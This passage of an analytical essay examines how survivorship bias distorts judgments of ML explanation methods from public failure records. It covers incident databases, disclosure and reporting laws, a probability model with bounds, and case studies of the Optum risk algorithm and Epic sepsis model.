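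It is unclear how strongly this supports the survivorship objection. The respondents volunteered after seeing open calls on LinkedIn, Slack and mailing lists and at workshops, so they may not be typical of developers. They also chose which projects to describe. Another group might have reported a different mix, although it would have to be very different to match the repository's.

A more serious limitation is that organizations can abandon a system without having found a fault in it. One organization abandoned a system for identifying high-risk labor operations because it couldn't measure what the system was supposed to predict. Another stopped developing its own language model after deciding that outsourcing the work would be cheaper or easier. A third team realized that a colleague's favored method wasn't scientifically rigorous. This last case resembles catching a fault before launch,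 but the team seems to have found the problem by thinking about the method, and nothing suggests that an importance score or a heatmap helped. The survey asked about the tools and methods used in each decision, but most respondents reported no specific decision-making process.

Both groups also leave out faults that developers repaired, because Chappidi and Singh wanted cases of abandonment and excluded systems that an organization had corrected and kept. If the bank in the earlier example removed postcode from its model and launched the new version, its case would appear in neither column of the table, yet cases like this may be the most common kind of pre-launch catch. The comparison is good evidence that the public record omits most of what happens before launch, but it doesn't show how much of the missing part consists of faults found with explanation methods.

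The choice of sources can easily affect what a study of abandoned systems finds. Johnson and colleagues began with cases they knew from research, then searched three incident databases, consulted experts and looked for cases outside the US and Europe. They selected 40 of the qualifying cases, partly because enough public documents existed to reconstruct what had happened. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems, mostly after deployment. Because the selection favored publicly documented cases, one would expect this pattern even if most abandonments happened before deployment.

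Few of the organizations that Johnson and colleagues studied publicly explained why they had abandoned a system, and the researchers suspect that some had unstated reasons, such as pressure from shareholders. If a company's engineers had inspected the model after a complaint and confirmed the fault, the news articles and court files might never mention it. The record may therefore understate the role of explanation methods even in cases that became public.

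For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues asked experts and searched media reports and official documents to find automated systems that government bodies had paused, cancelled or banned. They found 61 in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Three ended during development, nine after a pilot or test, and 31 after going into use. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that appeared to come before any use, although some police forces may already have tried the technology.

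If we leave out the bans, agencies cancelled 12 of 43 systems (28%) before full use. This share is somewhat higher than in the AIAAIC Repository, perhaps because governments have to publish more about their plans than companies do. But only three of the recorded cancellations happened during development, when a government would have the least to publish.

Of the 31 systems that agencies cancelled after putting them into use, 17 had attracted critical or investigative media coverage and 18 had faced a government review or legal challenge, so at least four had both. Publicity may have caused some of these cancellations, but it also made them easier to find. A failing system that an agency quietly turned off would probably not be among the 61.

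In about half of the 61 cases, officials or politicians doubted that the system worked, which made such doubts a more common reason for stopping than outside pressure. Even in a sample that favors public controversy, people inside an organization can evidently discover that a system is failing. Redden and colleagues classify these as doubts about effectiveness, which an agency could form by comparing predictions with results, without any explanation method.

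### What companies disclose after a harm

Companies volunteer little even about harms that the press has already covered. The AI Incident Database started tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023. Richards and colleagues report that by March 2025, only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

*Whose Risks Count?* is a larger test using incidents recorded between 2016 and September 2026. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The researchers compared 1,901 incidents involving these companies with the companies' filings from before and after each incident. They used language models to assign each incident and each relevant passage in the filings to one of 24 types of risk.

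In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next filing. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In one incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention that kind of risk. Tesla, by contrast, had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, many of which involved driver assistance.

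These figures count a general warning that AI may produce inaccurate output as disclosure of a specific case, which favors the companies. Disclosure has also improved, with the share of incidents involving an undisclosed type of risk falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. A company with a low reporting rate hasn't necessarily broken the rules, because one incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet.

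Investors have even less reason to care about a fault that a company fixed before launch, because it has harmed nobody and will probably cost the company nothing more. If companies reported fewer than 2% of incidents that were already in the news, they are unlikely to mention many faults that only their own staff know about.

All 1,901 incidents came from public databases, so the study can't show how many harms were never made public. Those may include harms from faults that a developer noticed after launch and corrected before anyone complained. If engineers used an explanation method to find such a fault, that success would be missing from the databases too, even though the system had already launched.

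### Do reporting laws reach faults fixed before launch?

A legal duty to report faults could make up for companies' reluctance to disclose them. The main AI incident laws require reports of certain harms, but they generally don't cover faults that a developer fixes before launch.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes two reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act. Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report them to the EU's AI Office. The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

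The starting date makes little difference to faults caught before launch because, as Paeth and colleagues note, the Act defines a serious incident by the harm involved. A bank that corrected its lending model before using it on any applicant would have no serious incident to report.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the few companies that develop the most advanced models to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control over a model. A developer could conceivably lose control of a model during testing, so the law may cover some events before launch. It would not cover an ordinary fault, such as reliance on a misleading cue, that a reviewer found and the developer fixed. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similarly narrow.

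Sources disagree about whether any other government requires such reports. The framework's researchers found no other AI-specific reporting duty as of May 2026. Wei and Heim, describing the situation in July 2025, also count a 2023 Chinese regulation requiring generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government. The sources may differ only on whether illegal content counts as an incident. Either way, the Chinese rule covers what a service produces, not faults its developer removed before launch.

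Reports under the European and American laws may also never reach the public. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and the Act doesn't require anyone to combine or publish them. The California and New York laws don't require public disclosure either. A company could therefore report a serious harm as required, and a researcher who relied on news and incident databases might still never learn of it.

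## How much can the hidden cases change the verdict?

Developers have little reason to publish the faults they catch before launch, and the main reporting laws don't require them to. Inspection could therefore catch most faults and still account for few of the public cases. A simple model shows how large the gap between these two shares can get and what it depends on.

### Inspection's share of the public cases

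Suppose inspection catches a share a of the faults present before launch, other pre-launch checks (mainly output tests) catch a share b, and the remaining 1 − a − b escape. A fault that more than one check would find is counted only under the check that finds it first. Developers fix every fault they catch. Each caught fault becomes public with probability q, and each escaped fault with probability p.

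Out of N faults, the public then hears of aqN inspection catches, bqN other pre-launch catches and (1 − a − b)pN escaped faults. Inspection's share of the public cases, S, is the number of public inspection catches divided by the number of public cases of every kind. N cancels, which leaves

S = aq / [(a + b)q + (1 − a − b)p].

If q and p are equal, S equals a, and the public record gives the true catch rate. As q shrinks relative to p, S falls further below a.

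Here is an invented example with 1,000 faults, a = 0.5, b = 0.2, q = 0.01 and p = 0.2:

| | All faults | Chance of becoming public | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection catches | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| Other pre-launch catches | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Escaped faults | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 67 |

Inspection caught half of all the faults, but it accounts for only 5 of the 67 public cases, or 7.5%.

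The distortion is easier to correct in a ratio. The public ratio of inspection catches to escaped faults is aq / [(1 − a − b)p], and the true ratio is a / (1 − a − b). So

true ratio = public ratio × p/q.

In the example, the public ratio is 5 to 60 and p/q is 20, which gives 100 to 60, the same as the true 500 to 300. The correction doesn't require N or b, or even the separate values of q and p. But someone has to supply p/q, and the public cases alone can't provide it. (Wald could work out the chance of surviving a hit because he knew how many bombers had set out.)

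In one case from medicine, researchers can check this correction against the hidden data. Drug companies must register the trials they intend to use for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the FDA knows about trials that never reached a journal. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* compares 105 antidepressant trials with the published literature. The FDA considered 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. Companies published 52 of the positive trials (98%) but only 25 of the others (48%), so negative or questionable trials make up half of the full set but 32% of the published one. Multiplying the published ratio of negative or questionable trials to positive ones, 25 to 52, by 98/48 recovers the true ratio of nearly one to one.

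In the journals, however, ten of the 25 published negative trials appeared as positive, because their reports left out unfavorable outcomes or switched which outcome was primary. As a result, only 15 of the 77 published trials looked negative, and 62 looked positive. Applying the same correction to these counts gives about one negative trial for every two positive ones, half the true ratio. Correcting for missing cases doesn't fix mislabeled ones. The same problem would arise with AI failures if, for example, a news story credited an output test with a discovery that began with an importance score.

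### Finding no inspection catch at all

Suppose a critic examines 60 public cases and finds none that inspection caught before launch. The ratio correction doesn't help here, because zero times any p/q is still zero. We can instead compare how surprising this result would be if inspection worked well with how surprising it would be if inspection worked badly.

Suppose a strong method catches half of all faults (a = 0.5) and a weak one catches 5% (a = 0.05), with b and p both still 0.2. Each public case has a chance S of being an inspection catch, so the chance of finding no inspection catches in 60 cases is (1 − S)⁶⁰. When q is 0.01, S is 7.5% for the strong method and 0.3% for the weak one, so the chance of finding none is about 1% for the strong method and 82% for the weak one. Finding none is therefore about 86 times as likely if the method is weak.

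This figure is the likelihood ratio, a common measure of how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another. (The philosopher Elliott Sober, who uses it to define the strength of evidence in work on observation selection effects, notes that other measures would need other definitions.) It depends heavily on q:

| Chance that a pre-launch catch becomes public (q) | Chance of no inspection catch in 60 cases, strong method | Same chance, weak method | Odds in favor of the weak method |
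|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, the same as p | Practically zero | 5% | About 5 × 10¹⁶ to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 82% | 86 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 61% | 98% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.0001 | 95% | 99.8% | 1.05 to 1 |

The top row shows the result if one ignores survivorship bias. Accounting for the bias at q = 0.01 removes nearly all of the apparent certainty, but 86 to 1 is still strong evidence. Someone who began by thinking the two catch rates equally likely should now be 99% confident that the method is weak, but only 62% confident if q = 0.001. To dismiss the critic's finding, one must therefore argue that q is very small compared with p, as well as point out that the public record leaves out pre-launch catches.

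The odds also depend on the number of public cases, n. When q is much smaller than p, the natural logarithm of the odds is roughly n × (q/p) × D, where D is the difference between the two methods' true ratios of catches to escaped faults (5/3 − 1/15, or 1.6). If q falls tenfold, the critic therefore needs about ten times as many cases to reach the same odds. At q = 0.001, the critic would need about 560 cases without an inspection catch to get back to 86 to 1.

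The value of q depends on the source, so a large number of incidents is not enough by itself. The AI Incident Database has well over a thousand, but its rules exclude most faults that never left testing. This puts q close to zero there, and even a complete absence of inspection catches would be very weak evidence. Company blogs and research papers can include such catches, so finding none there would be stronger evidence.

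In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer discusses a similar difficulty in studying the Earth's distant past. On what Brewer calls the Probabilistic View, missing evidence counts against a hypothesis when we would strongly expect to find that evidence if the hypothesis were true. Geologists usually can't expect that, yet they still appeal to missing evidence. Brewer argues that they are right to do so when it prompts them to investigate related assumptions. In the model, a strong method has a 99% chance of producing at least one public catch in 60 cases when q is 0.01, but a 39% chance when q is 0.001. If we accept Brewer's account, the absence of public catches is a good reason to find out what q is.

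A single public catch can change the odds a lot. If exactly one of the 60 cases were an inspection catch, the odds in favor of the weak method at q = 0.01 would fall from 86 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1. At q = 0.001, the odds would favor the strong method by about 15 to 1, because a weak method would hardly ever produce a public catch at that publicity rate. This calculation should be used with caution because it treats every inspection catch as equally likely to become public, and a company that sells an explanation tool may advertise the one success it has.

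### Counting failures per system

So far, the calculations have used only the mix of public cases. The number of public cases is also informative if we know how many systems developers launched. Suppose there were two of the 1,000 invented faults in each of 500 systems. With the strong method, 300 faults escape and the public hears of 60, or 0.12 per system. With the weak method, 750 escape and the public hears of 150, or 0.30 per system. Better inspection leaves fewer failures to publicize, even if developers never mention the faults they catch.

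If λ is the average number of faults per system before launch, the expected number of public failures per system is

λ(1 − a − b)p.

This has the advantage of not depending on q, but it still depends on λ and p. A rate of 0.12 could mean that inspection works well, that developers make few mistakes to begin with, or that reporters find few of the failures, and we can't tell which from the number of systems.

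Comparing developers can avoid part of this problem. Suppose one group inspects its models and another doesn't, and both have the same λ, b and p. Among 500 systems without inspection, 800 faults escape and the public hears of 160. With the strong method, the public hears of 60. The unknown λ and p cancel in the ratio 60/160, so inspection removed 62.5% of the faults that the other checks would have left. In practice the gap would probably be smaller, because without inspection, output tests might catch some of the faults that inspection would have found first.

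The two groups may also differ in other ways. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend a statistic called the E-value for judging comparisons based on AI incidents. For a risk ratio RR, it is RR + √[RR(RR − 1)]. The uninspected systems in the example have 2.7 times as many public failures, which gives an E-value of 4.8. To explain the whole difference, something unmeasured, such as a generally careless company culture, would have to be linked to both the lack of inspection and the public failures by a factor of at least 4.8. A smaller gap in publicity could also explain it. If failures at the uninspected companies were 2.7 times as likely to reach the news, inspection might have made no difference.

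For most kinds of AI, nobody knows how many systems are in use, but the FDA lists the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorized. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 43 of 903 such devices (4.8%) had been recalled, half of them within 1.2 years of approval. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes the kind of comparison that would be useful. The study matched every cleared device to the FDA's recall records and grouped the devices by whether the manufacturer had reported no clinical validation, a test on past data or a prospective trial. It used survival analysis to account for some devices having been on the market longer than others. This matters because the market is growing and the newest devices have had little time to fail. A later count, in *1,357 AI medical devices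 cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, is about 50% higher than 903.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information on clinical performance studies was one of the factors most strongly associated with recall. This suggests that failures per system can reveal something about pre-launch checks, even when nobody knows what those checks caught. The finding is not evidence about explanation methods, because clinical performance studies test a device's outputs. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of the faults that checks missed, since some are for physical hazards or slow software, and a device with a serious fault may stay on sale.

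Counting the systems is not always enough either, because some have far more users than others. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* warns that raw incident counts combine three things: how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. It estimates that the number of conversations in which a chatbot mishandled a US user's suicidal thoughts grew by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025. But the number in which users sought such support tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. Publicized failures could likewise increase because people use AI more, even if inspection works as well as before or better.

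### Some faults are easier to notice than others

The model gives every escaped fault the same chance of becoming public, which is wrong because a car crash gets into the news more easily than a slightly unfair credit score. OpenAI is linked to more of the incidents covered in *Whose Risks Count?* than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet. That may be because OpenAI has more users, more faults or more reporters watching it.

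Researchers who estimate deaths from incomplete records face the same difficulty. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that the records include about 62% to 81% of the deaths on that route and 53% to 72% of the fatal incidents. The share of deaths is higher because an incident that kills many people is more likely to be recorded than one that kills a few.

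The ratio correction still works when p and q vary, as long as p is the average publicity rate across all escaped faults, including obscure ones, and q is the average across all inspection catches. These averages depend on which faults the method catches, so two methods with the same catch rate can leave very different public records.

In another invented example, 500 faults are conspicuous and each has a 30% chance of becoming public if it escapes. Another 500 are subtle and each has a 2% chance. Output tests catch 100 of each kind, and q is 1% throughout. Methods A and B each catch 500 faults in total, but A is better at finding subtle faults and B is better at finding conspicuous ones.

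| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous faults caught | 150 | 350 |
| Subtle faults caught | 350 | 150 |
| Conspicuous faults that escape | 250 | 50 |
| Subtle faults that escape | 50 | 250 |
| Escaped faults that become public | 76 | 20 |
| Inspection's share of public cases | 6% | 19% |

Method A catches exactly as many faults as method B, but it looks about three times worse by its share of public cases and nearly four times worse by the number of public failures. Explanation methods may well resemble method A, since they are supposed to find misleading cues that an output test can miss. If so, the public record is more biased against them than the basic model implies. But this is a guess about which faults they find, and a method that resembled B would look better than it should.

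Some escaped faults are never discovered. A hospital's model might give slightly worse advice for one group of patients for years without a doctor noticing. The formula covers these faults as long as p is the chance that an escaped fault is publicized, counting the faults nobody discovers. In the first example, p = 0.2 could mean that people discover a quarter of the escaped faults and publicize 80% of those.

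This can mislead anyone estimating p. A researcher who collected known failures and checked how many had reached the news would get 80%, because the sample would leave out undiscovered faults. With q at 1%, the researcher would put p/q at 80 rather than 20 and conclude that inspection caught 6.7 faults for every one that escaped, when the true figure is 1.7. Anyone correcting for hidden successes therefore also has to allow for hidden failures, or the correction will make the method look better than it is. Of the 933 faults the public never hears about in that example, 240 escaped inspection.

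The assumption that developers fix whatever they catch also favors inspection. Experiments by Kaur and colleagues suggest that some people notice an odd explanation and approve the model anyway. If developers ignored 100 of the 500 faults they caught through inspection, those faults would reach deployment and cause about 20 more public failures. An outsider would probably count the faults behind those failures as ones that inspection had missed, when in fact it had caught them and nobody had acted.

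### Reporting a range instead of a number

Since nobody knows q or p, any single figure for the catch rate depends on a guess. The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification, a way to report only what the data and defensible assumptions support. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as partially identified if the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it.

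Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, starts by assuming nothing about the missing cases. Applied to faults, the catch rate is

a = (inspection's share of public cases × share of faults that are public) + (x × share of faults that are hidden),

where x is the share of hidden faults that inspection caught. With no assumptions, x can be anything from 0 to 1. In the first example, 67 of the 1,000 faults are public and 5 of them are inspection catches, so the catch rate lies between 0.5% and 93.8%. The width of that range is always equal to the hidden share, here 93.3%. In reality the position is even worse, because nobody knows the total is 1,000. The more hidden faults there could be, the closer the range gets to 0–100%.

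People who argue from publicized failures avoid this huge range only by assuming that hidden cases resemble public ones, so that x is 5/67. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski considers it rarely credible unless the data come from an ideal randomized experiment, and the incentives described earlier make it especially doubtful here.

Bounds this wide have long put people off. In the 1950s, the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers, but dropped the idea because the results were too conservative. Manski instead adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range. But stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

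Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, bounded Italy's infection rate early in the pandemic, when the country had tested only about 1.2% of its population. With no assumption about untested people, the bounds were at least 98.8 percentage points wide. They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was reasonable because tests went mainly to those with symptoms or known contacts. This assumption, together with limits on how inaccurate the tests could be, narrowed the range to between 0.3% and 51%.

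The natural counterpart for faults is to assume that p is at least as large as q, so that an escaped fault is at least as likely to become public as a pre-launch catch. On its own, this doesn't narrow the range in the example. Inspection might have caught only the 5 faults the public knows about, while other checks caught nearly all the rest, or it might have caught every hidden fault. The range narrows if we also assume that inspection catches and other pre-launch catches are equally likely to become public. The catch rate is then 7.5% if p and q are equal, and it rises toward 71% as p/q grows, because inspection accounts for 5 of the 7 public pre-launch catches. But this second assumption is much shakier, since a team might write up a striking heatmap and never mention a routine test. The 71% also rests on only seven cases, and the usual 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 7 runs from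 29% to 96%.

Sensitivity analysis is a simpler way to show how the answer depends on p/q. We recalculate the catch rate for several values of the ratio. If the public cases consist of I inspection catches, T other pre-launch catches and E escaped faults, and k = p/q, the estimated catch rate is Ik / [(I + T)k + E]. The middle column below applies this formula to the 67 public cases in the example. For the critic who finds no inspection catch in 60 cases, the last column gives the highest catch rate at which that result would have at least a 5% chance, assuming that other tests catch 20% of faults.

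| p/q | Estimated catch rate from 5 inspection catches in 67 cases | Highest plausible catch rate after none in 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 26% | 17% |
| 20 | 50% | 41% |
| 50 | 61% | 58% |
| 200 | 68% | 73% |

Finding no inspection catch would rule out almost any useful method if p and q were equal, but hardly anything if their ratio were 200, because the assumption about other tests already caps the catch rate at 80%.

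Readers can also use the table to find how strong the bias would have to be to overturn a conclusion. There are 12 public escaped faults for each public inspection catch, so p/q would have to be 12 for inspection to have caught as many faults as escaped. A critic who thinks 12 is implausibly high can reasonably keep a low opinion of the method, but someone who thinks p/q is in the hundreds can't conclude much from these cases.

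Mathur (2024), in *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis*, takes this approach to its limit for medical studies. If journals were three times as likely to publish favorable results, an analyst could correct for this by giving each unfavorable study three times the weight. If she doesn't know the true factor, she can assume it is infinite and drop the favorable studies. In a reanalysis of 99 trials of a gentler needle for spinal taps, this changed the risk of headache relative to a standard needle from 0.50 to 0.71, which is still a benefit. For a class of cancer drugs, the benefit disappeared. We can't use this test to defend the verdict on inspection. Medical studies with unfavorable results still contain an estimate of the treatment's effect, but dropping every pre-launch catch would leave us with only 60 escaped faults, and we can't calculate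 a catch rate from those alone.

Manski and Molinari object to how researchers usually do sensitivity analysis, because every row may rest on assumptions that nobody believes. A table that stops at p/q = 5 will make inspection look bad, and one that starts at 50 will make it look good. It is better to choose a range for p/q, defend it, and report all the catch rates it allows. If the defensible range were 5 to 200, the 67 cases in the example would give a catch rate of 26% to 68%.

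*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) gives a formula that takes the user's limits on how much more likely infected people are to get tested and turns them into bounds on the infection rate. Even the weakest assumption, that infected people are at least as likely as uninfected people to get tested, was enough to put Italy's infection fatality rate well above that of flu by mid-April 2020.

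Stoye also found that an assumption can determine the answer before anyone collects data. Manski and Molinari assumed that 10% to 40% of negative test results were wrong, so their upper bound on infections could never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. The 80% cap in the table's last column is a mild example of this. It would be worse to assume that inspection catches at least 30% of faults because developers say they find it useful, and then present 30% as a finding.

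Srivastava and Sah propose applying Manski's bounds to incident databases and note that the interval widens as the share of unreported incidents grows, but they leave the calculation to future work. The defensible range for p/q may be too wide to support any estimate. Under a rule in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the analyst should decline to estimate a quantity if its plausible values span more than a factor of 100.

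Collecting more news stories would not narrow the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that problems of this kind persist however large the sample, and that only a different and better type of data can reduce them. If the public record grew a hundredfold, to 500 inspection catches, 200 other pre-launch catches and 6,000 escaped faults, random error would nearly disappear, but a p/q between 5 and 200 would still give a catch rate of 26% to 68%.

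## Which conclusions from published failures hold despite the hidden cases?

Survivorship bias undermines only the conclusions that depend on the missing cases, which here are the problems developers caught before launch. Some of the conclusions critics draw from the published failures of deployed algorithms don't depend on those cases.

| Conclusion | Could hidden pre-launch catches overturn it? | What else could be wrong with it |
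|---|---|---|
| Explanation methods have a low catch rate | Yes | Some escaped faults also stay hidden |
| Once a system is in use, outsiders with outcome data expose most known faults | No | Developers may quietly fix the faults they find after launch |
| Inspection missed this particular fault | No | Perhaps nobody inspected the model |
| Certain kinds of fault escape inspection | No, unless it means that they escape more often than other kinds | Perhaps nobody inspected the models |

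### "Explanation methods have a low catch rate"

This conclusion depends on how many faults inspection caught before launch, which can't be counted from published failures. To correct for the missing cases, a critic would need to know how much more often faults become public when they escape inspection than when they are caught before launch, and nobody has measured that.

Published failures can support the weaker claim that explanation methods miss some faults, which few defenders of these methods would dispute. The claim holds if people used the methods to inspect some of the failed models and didn't find the faults.

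### "Outsiders with outcome data expose most known faults"

This claim is only about faults found after launch, so faults that developers caught and removed before launch don't affect it, however many went unreported.

Uneven publicity after launch can make outsiders appear to find a larger share of faults than they do. Suppose developers find 60 faults in their running systems and outsiders find 40. Outsiders publicize half of theirs, because they usually look for faults in order to publicize them, and developers publicize 5%. The public then hears of 20 faults from outsiders and 3 from developers, so outsiders account for 87% of the known faults but only 40% of all those found. In this example, it would be true that outsiders found most of the known faults, but false that they found most of the faults discovered after launch.

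The words "with outcome data" also need some care, because discovering a harm may take no data at all. Johnson and colleagues separate discovery from diagnosis, in which people gather further evidence about the system. In the Arkansas home care case, one beneficiary wrote in to ask the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessments. It would be safer to say that outsiders usually work from a system's decisions, and that some later collect outcome data.

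### "Inspection missed this fault"

One case can prove that a review using an explanation method can miss a fault, however many successes are hidden. But the record has to show that someone applied the method to the model, that the fault was already there, and that the review didn't find it. A case doesn't count if the reviewer found the fault and a manager launched the model anyway, because the inspection worked and the failure was organizational.

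Ideally, the record should also show why the review failed. The heatmap may give no sign of the fault, or the reviewer may not recognize a fault that is clearly visible, as happened with the spike at age 38 in Kaur and colleagues' experiment. Better methods might help in the first case, and better training in the second.

Critics often cite two failures in American medicine, and researchers have documented both unusually well. Neither comes with a record of an inspection.

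#### A health-risk algorithm that predicted cost

US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use algorithms to decide who needs them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the program.

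The researchers compared the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients who had the same risk scores. If H is a patient's health and R is the score, a fair algorithm in their sense has

E[H | R, White] = E[H | R, Black],

meaning that Black and White patients with equal scores are equally sick on average. They weren't. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. In a simulation that removed the gap, the Black share of the patients above that line rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

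The cause was that the developer had trained the algorithm to predict patients' medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they got less care. An algorithm that predicts their costs correctly will therefore underestimate their needs.

The team found the bias by accident. According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), they were studying the effects of the care programs when they ran routine statistical checks on the hospital's data. This outcome audit revealed the bias, but to diagnose its cause the researchers also relied on unusual access to the algorithm's inputs and knowledge of what it was trained to predict. They point out that outsiders without such access can usually document a disparity but only guess at its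 cause.

Obermeyer and colleagues mention no earlier inspection by the manufacturer, which *Nature* identified as Optum, or by its customers. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight large insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment on the results. We therefore can't count the case as a fault that inspection missed.

We can count this failure as one that output testing missed. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. This one predicted cost well for both races. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The algorithm would have passed even an audit that compared the races, if that audit had used cost as the outcome.

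A perfect explanation of the model would not, on its own, have shown the fault. A reviewer who knew exactly how the score depended on every diagnosis, prescription and past bill would have seen that race had no direct effect, because the developer had left it out of the inputs, and she might have found that reassuring. She might also have seen that past spending affected the score, but past spending is a sensible predictor of future spending. The fault lay in the relationship between spending and need. If Black and White patients with the same illnesses had received the same care, the same formula would not have had this bias, yet a perfect explanation of it would have been identical.

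A reviewer could still have suspected the problem without any explanation method by putting two facts together. Using cost was standard in the industry, and researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs.

What did expose the effect of the target was comparing models trained on different ones. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, changing only what each predicted, and looked at the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

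| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three are defensible ways to find patients who need help, but the share of selected patients who are Black nearly doubles from the first to the last. The manufacturer repeated the researchers' main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Together, they then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%.

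Optum nevertheless called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", arguing that the cost model was only one of many things meant to guide selection, the most important being the doctor's expertise. The enrollment figures give that argument little support. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

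#### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the medical records company Epic Systems released a model that calculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

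The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which means it would rank a random hospitalization with sepsis above a random one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709). Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The model caught only 183 sepsis cases that doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

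As with the risk algorithm, people who didn't work for the developer found the problem by comparing outputs with outcomes. But results can differ between such tests. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), an earlier test in five hospitals, found the model moderately accurate and better than the warning system those hospitals already had. Epic cited work from the same Colorado health system in its defense.

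Researchers have since suggested why the model did badly. In *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (MedCity News, 2021), Wong said that Epic had trained the model on hospital billing codes, so it learned to identify patients whom the hospital would bill for sepsis. Epic had also defined the onset of sepsis as when a clinician intervened.

A later analysis of 77,000 adult patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), suggests a related problem. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted its predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% when they counted predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers think the model may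 have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists the use of antibiotics as an input among the likely causes.

This case comes closer to showing that inspection missed a fault, because the model was fairly easy to read. It was a penalized logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a risk. Epic told MedCity News that hospital administrators could see the full formula and all the inputs, but none of these studies reports whether any hospital inspected them or what its staff concluded. Epic's developers must have known that antibiotics were an input. They may have considered this reasonable, since patients with sepsis do get antibiotics, or they may never have discussed it.

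A perfect explanation would have revealed part of the fault by showing how much a patient's score depended on antibiotics, since a clinician would know that doctors prescribe them after suspecting an infection. But it would not have shown that the developers had trained the model on billing codes, and it could not have produced the 63% figure, which requires data on real patients.

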